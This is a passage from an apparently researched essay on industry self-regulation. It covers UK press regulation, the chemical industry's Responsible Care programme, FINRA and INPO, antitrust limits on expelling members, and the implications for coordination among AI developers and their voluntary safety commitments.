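Publishers called this a punishment for telling the truth. In a speech quoted on his website, Lord Black, who had chaired PressBoF when Northern & Shell left, summed up the message to newspapers as "Join a state-backed regulator or we will close you down". Opposition extended beyond the owners of the papers that Leveson had criticized. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2024) and nine other organizations representing news outlets, journalists and campaigners also urged repeal.

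Supporters of section 40 answered that a publisher could avoid the costs by joining a recognized regulator. The government had claimed that the section would ruin publishers, and Christopher Whitmey requested the evidence under freedom of information law. The department refused until the Information Commissioner ordered it to disclose the material, which Whitmey received in November 2024. Writing for Inforrm (2024), he concluded that the material did not support the claim.

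By then the government had already decided, in 2018, not to bring section 40 into force, and section 50 of the *Media Act 2024* repealed it from July 24, 2024. Section 40 never applied to any case, so nobody knows whether it would have led the large publishers to join. Its supporters needed a penalty heavy enough to outweigh publishers' objections to state-backed regulation, but making the penalty heavier also strengthened those objections.

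### IPSO and the papers outside it

Most of the large publishers, including Northern & Shell, joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which replaced the PCC in September 2014. Ponsford, in *Media Bill passed protecting public service broadcasters and repealing Section 40*, calls IPSO the UK's main press regulator. IPSO has never sought official recognition, and the only recognized regulator, Impress, has mostly small publishers as members.

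IPSO has written contracts with its members, whereas the PCC relied on implied ones. The contracts let IPSO order corrections, investigate serious failures and fine a publisher up to £1 million. A court could enforce such a fine, but IPSO fined nobody in its first ten years. Its defenders can point to the many corrections it has ordered, while its critics think publishers have little reason to fear a fine.

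The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* stayed out of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) and handle complaints through their own systems. The satirical magazine *Private Eye* belonged to neither IPSO nor its predecessor, the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). These publications hardly stayed out because they had the most to hide, and the *Guardian* did more than any other paper to expose phone hacking. Membership adds little for a publisher that already has a strong reputation.

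### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's self-regulation program, appealed most to companies with weaker records. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 by creating Responsible Care and making it a condition of membership.

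The six codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, contained more than 100 management practices, on matters from plant safety to relations with neighbors, but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by its own account it never did. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

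King and Lenox considered whether peer pressure, shared knowledge and new habits improved members even without penalties, or whether companies joined for the good name and did little to earn it. To find out, they used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants must report their emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

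King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of one can do far more harm than a pound of another. They based the weights on the size of spill that federal rules treat as an emergency, so a chemical with a one-pound limit counted 5,000 times as heavily as isopropyl alcohol, whose limit is 5,000 pounds. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and classed plants that emitted more as dirty for their type and those that emitted less as clean.

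Large firms, well-known firms and firms that mainly made chemicals were more likely to belong. Firms that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to belong, as were firms in the dirtier branches of the industry.

Members improved no faster than non-members. In the models that compared firms with one another, members improved more slowly relative to similar plants. King and Lenox also compared each firm only with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between firms. In those models, the effect of membership was too small to distinguish from chance. But these models can estimate the effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that members did worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that they did no better.

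The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members; members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier in 1990 only because they reported more carefully.

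### Did membership make pollution worse?

Companies that expect trouble cutting their pollution may be most attracted to a program that offers advice. Slow progress among members would then reflect who joined, and the program might still have helped.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons firms join. A firm joins as a whole, so conditions at one plant can affect whether its other plants become members. For example, if local politics pushed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining would become more worthwhile for Dow, and its Louisiana plant would become a member too. But the New Jersey politics would give Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. Differences in membership that arise this way are closer to accidental, which makes the comparison between members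 and non-members fairer.

A study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9 percent relative to an equivalent plant outside the program. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that air pollution per employee increased by 7 to 9 percent, and only in some versions of the model. Their method also assumes that a firm does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. They tested that assumption statistically, but a large company has good reason to reuse technology that works. They did not find in either the draft or the later version that the program reduced pollution on average.

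The program may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce routine emissions. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. Members may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbors, who may never notice it.

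### Why a weak program attracts the wrong members

Economists call the underlying problem adverse selection, in which an offer attracts the people who will cost the seller most, as when cheap health insurance draws mainly the sick. Membership in an environmental program works partly like insurance. After a spill, a company can tell a court or a journalist that it followed the industry's accepted practice, and this defense is worth most to the companies most likely to have a spill.

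The table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars a year, to compare two firms that are deciding whether to join.

| | Cleaner firm | Dirtier firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the badge | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Membership dues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost of really following the code | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Gain from joining if nobody checks | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Gain from joining if every cheat loses the badge | 0.2 | −1.5 |

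If nobody checks, both firms join and the dirtier one gains seven times as much as the cleaner one. If every firm that breaks the code loses the badge, the dirtier firm stays out. Occasional enforcement is much less effective. With a one-in-five chance of losing the badge, the dirtier firm could still join, ignore the code and expect to gain $2.7 million.

King and Lenox found no sign between 1991 and 1996 that membership was losing value or that cleaner firms were leaving. Both should happen once customers and officials learn who the members are. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, explains that large firms such as Dow and DuPont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that they stayed and tolerated the laggards. A weak program can therefore last for years if a few committed members lend credibility to the rest.

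Lenox also describes his 2003 study with Jennifer Nash of more than 4,000 American firms and four trade association programs in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

The main programs in those industries differed widely around 2000, as Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, shows.

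| Members | Is the code compulsory for members? | Outside checks | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical makers (Responsible Care) | Yes | Optional | Naming laggards to other members |
| Chemical distributors | Yes | Compulsory | Expulsion |
| Forest and paper companies | Yes | Optional | Expulsion |
| Textile makers | No | None | Peer pressure |

Four programs are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, because they also differed in their customers and in the harm their members could do. An association whose members are mostly clean may also find it easier to expel the others.

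Chemical distributors show why some associations are willing to expel members. In 1995 their association ended the memberships of three companies that refused to take part in a review of their environmental policies, and it later ended nine more when companies refused on-site audits. The pressure came from chemical manufacturers, which had to check their distributors under Responsible Care and could stop supplying those that failed. Distributors valued membership because it helped them keep their suppliers, and because a single strict audit saved them the trouble of a separate inspection by every supplier.

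Responsible Care was stricter with its members' business partners than with the members themselves. Nash describes a study of 16 chemical companies. All 16 had begun auditing the firms that carried their products, and a few had dropped distributors that fell short.

### Did outside certification help?

The industry responded to its critics. In 2002 Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council said the council had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security program with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

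King thinks these changes worked. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says his research with Lenox helped bring them about, and he cites a 2005 paper they wrote, which found that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But certification became compulsory the same year that paper appeared, so it could not measure the effect of the requirement.

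Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants and found no discernible average effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, or one confined to a few plants.

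The disappointing results may be due to what the auditors checked. Nash reports that under the earlier, optional version, they confirmed that a company had a documented plan for emergencies such as transport accidents, but did not judge whether the plan worked. The later certificates likewise covered management systems, so a plant could pass without reducing its emissions. Certification raised the chance of catching a company with no system, but was unlikely to catch one with a good system and high emissions.

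King also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the industry. The association had wanted both a better reputation and better performance, but its members could profit from a better reputation alone.

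## How much of the enforcement came from the state, and when does the state forbid it?

Neither the British press body nor the American chemical association could stop a firm from doing business, so firms risked little by defying them. American stockbrokers risk much more, because a firm that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal in securities with the public. Congress added that penalty in stages to rules that brokers had written for themselves.

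### From club rules to federal law

Courts and prosecutors helped exchanges before any federal agency supervised them. In the 1880s the Chicago Board of Trade, a market for grain and other commodities, was losing business to bucket shops, outside firms that took bets on prices without placing customers' orders on an exchange. Bucket shops needed the board's price quotations, and the board tried to cut off their access. In *Board of Trade v. Christie* (1905), the Supreme Court compared the quotations to a trade secret and upheld an order that stopped one operator from using them. *In Defense of Market Self-Regulation* (Keaveny 2005) describes how the board also used undercover detectives and expelled members involved in bucket shops, while Illinois indicted 281 people under a state law. By keeping outsiders from using what members had produced, the courts raised V, the value of membership.

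The New York Stock Exchange came under federal supervision after refusing to reform itself. The SEC Historical Society reports that President Hoover asked the exchange to outlaw stock pools and that it refused. Few people in Washington wanted officials to run the exchanges day by day, so the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 relied on the exchanges' own rules and discipline. To register with the SEC, as the Act required, every exchange needed rules for punishing conduct "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade", a phrase from the New York exchange's constitution. The SEC could order changes to many of those rules. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" and hope never to use it.

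The 1934 Act mainly raised p, the chance of punishment, because an exchange that tolerated misconduct could now lose its registration and the SEC could pursue brokers itself. It also raised F, the fine, by adding federal penalties for fraud and manipulation.

Thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges, in the over-the-counter market, and no membership body had much control over them. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations under SEC supervision, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year. Congress gave dealers a reason to join by letting the association forbid its members to offer non-members the discounts that dealers normally gave one another. If a new share sold to the public at $20 and to members at $19.25, a member earned $750 by reselling 1,000 shares, while a non-member had to pay $20 and earned nothing. Without the statute,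 competitors who agreed on such a rule would have risked an antitrust suit.

Some dealers still stayed out, and from the 1960s the SEC regulated them directly. In 1983 Congress ended that option by requiring nearly all brokers who dealt with the public to join a registered association. The NASD was the only one open to them, so for most firms V became the value of the whole business.

In 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms, and the new body took the name FINRA. Many of the largest brokers had belonged to both the NASD and the exchange and followed two rulebooks.

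| Step | What changed | Effect on the compliance condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 Act | Exchanges had to register and to discipline their members | Raised p and F |
| 1938 Maloney Act | An association could deny dealers' discounts to outsiders | Raised V |
| 1975 amendments | The SEC had to approve new rules and could review exchanges' penalties | Raised p for rules that members would rather ignore |
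| 1983 amendments | Nearly all brokers serving the public had to join an association | Raised V to most of the value of the business |
| 2007 merger | One body replaced two for the largest firms | Lowered C, and probably raised p a little |

The law gives FINRA less help with collecting fines. The NASD expelled the brokerage Fiero Brothers and fined it and its owner $1 million. They didn't pay, and FINRA sued. A federal appeals court held in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that Congress had not given FINRA the power to collect its fines in court. A broker who has left the business for good can therefore refuse to pay, so FINRA, like a private club, can take no more from a member than membership is worth. It can still collect large fines from brokers who want to stay in the business, because the law has made membership so valuable.

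Companies that list their shares seem to obey with much less pressure. Min and Jin (2021), in *Relational Enforcement of Stock Exchange Rules*, collected 838 enforcement actions that American exchanges took in 2019. Most concerned mechanical requirements such as a minimum share price of $1, and exchanges usually gave companies more time instead of delisting them. Yet in separate data on S&P 1500 boards, they found virtually no breaches of the exchanges' governance rules. They attribute this compliance to a long relationship that both sides value. The exchanges are not the only source of pressure, because companies also have to describe their boards in filings with the SEC, and a false filing can break federal law.

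### Why the threat of inspection matters

An SRO that answers only to its members has a reason to investigate them too rarely, even if they compete hard for customers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) explain why in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, using a model in which an SRO chooses how often to investigate and how to punish fraud, and members then compete by offering contracts to customers.

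A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. An adviser looks after a customer's money and could steal $1,000 of it. Let q be the chance of an investigation, which always uncovers a theft, and let W be the adviser's profit on the account. An honest adviser keeps W. A thief keeps W + 1,000 if nobody investigates and loses everything otherwise. Honesty pays if

W ≥ (1 − q) × (W + 1,000), or W ≥ 1,000 × (1 − q)/q.

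If the SRO investigates half the time, the adviser needs a profit of $1,000 to stay honest. If it investigates nine times in ten, $111 is enough. A rival cannot win the customer by accepting a smaller profit, because the customer would expect the cheaper adviser to steal. Rare investigations therefore keep advisers' profits high even if they never agree on prices.

Customers also cover the SRO's $2,000 cost for each investigation through their fees, and a customer will pay up to $2,300 in all. The SRO's members want the lowest q at which customers still buy, while customers want the q that makes their total bill smallest.

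| Who determines the rate | Chance of investigation, q | Adviser's profit, W | Cost of investigations | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRO left alone | 0.40 | $1,500 | $800 | $2,300 |
| SRO facing a government threat | 0.58 | $724 | $1,160 | $1,884 |
| Customers | 0.71 | $408 | $1,420 | $1,828 |

The middle row assumes that the government can add its own investigations at $3,000 each, so raising q by one percentage point costs it $30 per customer. If the SRO stopped at 0.40, the next point would cut the adviser's profit by $61, and the government would step in. At 0.58 the next point would cut that profit by only $29, and the government would not step in. Members gain nothing by leaving the extra work to officials, since their profit falls either way, so the SRO raises q to 0.58 itself. DeMarzo and colleagues reach the same general result, in which the SRO does just enough to keep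 the government out.

The threat fails if government inspection is too expensive. In the example, officials would not step in even at 0.40 if each investigation cost more than about $6,000. The model also assumes that the victims are customers who can take their money elsewhere, which limits how low an SRO can set q. An SRO whose rules protect strangers doesn't have that limit, and it could set q close to zero unless somebody else threatened to act.

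### The nuclear operators' body

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident, protects people outside the industry. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, examine each plant about every two years. INPO grades plants from 1 (the best) to 5 and shows the results to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, which embarrasses the owners of weak plants.

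A poor INPO grade can raise an operator's insurance premiums as well as embarrass it. Federal rules require operators to carry insurance for cleaning up their sites, and the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has made INPO membership a condition of cover and used INPO's grades in setting premiums. An operator that left INPO would therefore risk losing its insurance, and with it the right to run the plant. Much of V comes from this federal requirement, even though a private body decides the grade.

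INPO criticized Philadelphia Electric's management of its Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the company made serious changes. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then told the company's directors that its senior managers were at fault, and within months the company's president and chairman had both left. The plant could not restart until the NRC agreed.

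INPO had identified the problem early, and its pressure probably did more than the shutdown order to change who ran the company. But its warnings had little effect while the reactors were still earning money.

INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which its defenders say encourages operators to be frank. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The public therefore has to rely on the NRC to notice if INPO becomes lenient, but both can miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been developing for years, and neither body had caught it.

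Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after Three Mile Island. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same period. No similar group of American plants was overseen by only one of the two, so their effects are hard to separate.

### When expulsion becomes an illegal boycott

American antitrust law can make the strongest private penalty illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without this weighing. For much of the twentieth century, courts also treated many group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, as illegal *per se*.

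The Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers and textile makers, lost its enforcement system this way. To stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, which the law did not protect, members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent shoppers to check, held hearings and fined members who broke the boycott. Its members sold more than 60 percent of the dresses in the higher price range, so a shop could hardly do without them.

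In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Trade Commission could ban the scheme. The guild had wanted to show that copying harmed the industry and that its methods were reasonable. The court said this would not excuse the boycott, even if copying were unlawful, because the guild had set itself up as a private government with its own tribunals. The guild had done nearly everything right by the standards Ostrom drew from forests and fisheries. It monitored members closely, heard disputes and controlled something outsiders needed.

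A statute backed the New York Stock Exchange's self-regulation, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows how far that helped. Harold Silver ran two Dallas securities firms that did not belong to the exchange but traded over the counter with its members, relying on direct telephone lines to the members' offices. Over-the-counter trading had no central floor, so a dealer without quick access to other dealers' prices lost business.

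Exchange rules required members to get permission for such lines. The exchange gave temporary approval in the summer of 1958. In February 1959 it ordered members to disconnect Silver without warning him, and the lines were gone by early March. Silver telephoned, wrote and traveled to New York to ask why, and officials repeatedly told him the exchange did not disclose its reasons. He said one of his firms soon stopped operating and the other shrank badly. He sued under the Sherman Act, asking for an injunction and triple damages.

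The trial judge held that the exchange had organized an illegal boycott and that its duties under the 1934 Act did not extend to Silver's kind of trading. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the Act required the exchange to supervise its members' dealings and so exempted it from antitrust law. The Supreme Court then heard the case.

The Supreme Court rejected both positions. Without the 1934 Act, it said, the disconnection would have been illegal *per se*. The members' promise to obey the exchange's rules did not change this, because agreeing in advance to future boycotts does not excuse them. But Congress had told exchanges to regulate themselves, and controlling members' contacts with unreliable outsiders was part of that job. The court reconciled the two laws by holding that the 1934 Act displaced antitrust law only to the minimum extent necessary to make the Act work.

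The exchange failed that test because it gave Silver no explanation and no chance to reply. Refusing a hearing did nothing to protect investors, so the Act could not justify it. The court did not decide whether the exchange had good reasons to distrust Silver, and the exchange's decision might have been lawful if it had followed a fair procedure.

The court also gave weight to the limits on the SEC's power in 1963. The SEC could ask an exchange to change a rule but could not review how the exchange applied it to one firm, so only an antitrust court could check for abuse. The justices noted that the SEC could already review the NASD's disciplinary decisions and that a case about them would be different. After the 1975 amendments extended this kind of review to exchanges, heavier supervision gave SROs more protection from antitrust suits. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court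 held that even fixed commissions were immune because the SEC had power over them.

Supervision has this effect only if the state actually carries it out. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, told people who were not dentists to stop selling teeth-whitening services. The board argued that federal antitrust law did not apply to it because it was a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court disagreed because no state official outside the trade had actively supervised the dentists' decision.

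Courts give a club more freedom to expel members when it has little market power. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative for office supply shops, expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that this was not automatically illegal unless the expelled shop could show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed in order to compete. This is a problem for private enforcement, because expulsion deters members only if they badly need what the club provides, and the more they need it, the more closely courts will examine the expulsion.

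### Sports and the London exchange

European competition law leads to a similar result. The International Skating Union, which governs speed skating and figure skating, could ban skaters for life for entering events it had not approved. Two Dutch speed skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, complained to the European Commission after the rule discouraged them from joining a planned commercial event in Dubai. The Commission ruled against the federation in 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the main findings on December 21, 2023.

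On the same day the court ruled against UEFA and FIFA in the Super League case. It accepted that a federation may require approval for new competitions and punish those who ignore the requirement. But a federation that also runs its own competitions has an interest in refusing rivals, so it must decide by published criteria that are objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. UEFA and FIFA had no such criteria when they threatened the clubs. The court also held that a worthy aim cannot by itself justify an agreement that by its very nature restricts competition. The parties would have to prove that the agreement brings specific benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them and that some competition remains.

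In Britain, a competition case ended a London Stock Exchange rule that protected investors along with one that overcharged them. The exchange fixed minimum commissions. It also required "single capacity", under which brokers acted only for customers, while separate firms called jobbers traded on their own account. A broker therefore had no shares of his own to push on a customer. The Office of Fair Trading took the exchange's rulebook to the Restrictive Practices Court, and in 1983 the government agreed to drop the case if the exchange ended fixed commissions.

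Brokers who now had to compete on price could not earn enough from commissions alone, so the exchange abandoned single capacity too. Both changes took effect on October 27, 1986, known as Big Bang. The extra profit from fixed commissions had helped pay for the separation of brokers from dealers, which customers valued, much as such profit had supported the price of a seat in New York. Parliament replaced some of the lost protection with the Financial Services Act 1986, which set up new SROs under a supervising board.

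### Expulsion without government review

The Constitution sets another limit when the law makes membership compulsory. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, for misusing customers' money and charging unfair fees. While Alpine's internal appeal was pending, FINRA accused it of ignoring an interim order and began a faster proceeding that could have expelled it immediately. Alpine could have asked the SEC to reverse the expulsion, but it would probably have lost its customers before the SEC ruled.

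In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the case. The court found that Alpine was likely to win its argument that Congress cannot hand government power to a private body unless an agency keeps control of it. The decision was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers alone, but it means that expulsion, the fastest and heaviest penalty in American self-regulation, now has to wait for SEC review. An ordinary club doesn't face this restriction because its members are free to carry on their business elsewhere.

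Opponents of FINRA want the courts to go further. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA enforces federal law through people whom neither the president nor an agency head appointed, which would violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument in a brief supporting a challenge to FINRA, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The appeals court in the Alpine case did not settle it. If courts accepted the argument, Congress could still require firms to obey an SRO, but it would have to place the SRO's enforcement staff under officials appointed as the clause requires.

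### Did the state displace rules that worked?

The British economist Philip Booth makes an argument about London similar to Stringham's about New York. In *Thatcher: The Myth of Deregulation* (2015), he argues that Big Bang, which most people remember as deregulation, replaced private regulation with regulation by statute. He is right about the sequence of events. The exchange ran its own rulebook for well over a century, and this ended because of the government's competition case, not because private enforcement had collapsed.

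Their account is less convincing on how independent of the state the older system was. British law had required securities dealers to hold licenses since the late 1930s but exempted members of the London exchange, which gave firms another reason to belong. Keaveny shows that the Chicago board needed the Supreme Court and the state's prosecutors to deal with outsiders. A House committee concluded in 1934 that at the New York exchange "private leadership seeking to make changes must be given Government help and protection", a passage the Supreme Court later quoted in *Silver*.

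That committee was defending a bill, and private rules can be imperfect and still work better than the alternatives. Keaveny, who supports self-regulation under government oversight, says critics should compare it with regulation by government alone or with no oversight. But the state did more to enforce rules that protected outsiders than Booth and Stringham acknowledge.

### What AI companies may agree on in 2026

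Without government oversight, SAFA, the AI developers' planned standards body, would avoid the problem FINRA faced in *Alpine*, but would also lack the supervision that protects FINRA from antitrust suits.

AI companies also have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies called them outdated, partly because they did not cover technologies such as AI (American Action Forum, *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*). Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, dissented, saying the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark" (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The agencies asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026 (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*,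 2026) and were still working on it in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026).

American officials have avoided taking a firm position on collaboration between AI companies. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April Omeed Assefi, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but also wanted to make sure that companies followed the rules on sharing information and collaborating. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that in September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

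The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider the safety argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was bad. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers on a standards committee, one of whom worked for a competitor, had arranged an official letter that made a small company's boiler safety device look dangerous. The court held the standards body liable.

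The table applies these decisions to agreements that AI companies might make. The right-hand column is an inference from the older cases, and a court could rule differently on a particular agreement.

| Agreement between AI companies | Closest precedent | Likely risk under US law |
|---|---|---|
| Share test methods and warnings about dangerous flaws | Ordinary joint research | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
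| Publish a safety standard that anyone may adopt | *Hydrolevel* | Low, if no company can turn it against a rival |
| Deny a safety label to a company that fails the standard | *Silver*, *Northwest Stationers* | Moderate, and lower with published criteria and a hearing |
| Ask chip or cloud suppliers to refuse non-members | *Fashion Originators' Guild* | High |
| Slow down training or delay releases together | *Professional Engineers* | High, even if the motive is safety |

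Each company may still decide on its own to slow down or adopt a standard. A 2004 law also gives standards bodies some protection if they notify the agencies and use open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal. Courts must then apply the rule of reason to their standard setting, and a successful plaintiff gets single rather than triple damages. But the law covers the body, not its participating companies, and it was written for voluntary standards. It would do little to protect an agreement to punish outsiders.

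A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department would currently challenge a proposed plan. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). But a favorable letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

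Some people want Congress to remove the antitrust risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. An article in Lawfare suggests a safe harbor modeled on the exemption Congress gave companies for sharing information about cyberattacks. Senators had tried earlier in 2026 to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

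The request became much more contentious in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an intentional slowdown of AI development and an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate it. Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the established companies cooperate. By October the administration was calling the companies' bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse.

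The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, gives the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance or prompt business review letters. One said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that reduced competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety. The panel's reluctance to exempt large companies is more telling because the Chamber is a business lobby, but a few selected experts cannot show what the whole profession thinks.

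The panel's preferred remedy would suit joint testing better than a joint slowdown. A letter can reassure companies that their plan is probably lawful, but it cannot legalize an unlawful agreement. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors seeking a binding slowdown may lobby together for a law without breaking the Sherman Act, even if the law would hurt their rivals. If Congress passed such a law, it would bind companies that had never joined SAFA.

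## What have AI developers promised together, and have they kept it?

Congress could bind every AI developer to common safety rules, but in September 2026 it was deadlocked over AI legislation, which President Trump also opposed (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Developers' shared rules have therefore come mostly from promises to governments or to one another.

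| Undertaking | Who took it on | Main promise | Who checks | Announced penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Seven companies, later 16 | Test models, share information on risks, guard model weights | Nobody | None |
| Frontier Model Forum (July 2023) | Four companies, six by May 2024 | Work together on safety research and good practice | The members | None |
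| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish limits on acceptable risk and stay within them | Nobody | None |
| Pre-release access (June 2026) | Any developer that agrees | Let the federal government examine a model before release | Government testers | None |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (September 2026) | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | Auditors, apparently of the company's choosing | None |

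### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, partly through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They also promised to share information about risks with each other and with governments, to publish reports on what their models could and could not do, and to guard their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

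The July version covered only models more powerful than any on the market. A company that trailed the leaders could have released one model after another without the promise applying to any of them. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best, but it never set up a way to monitor compliance.

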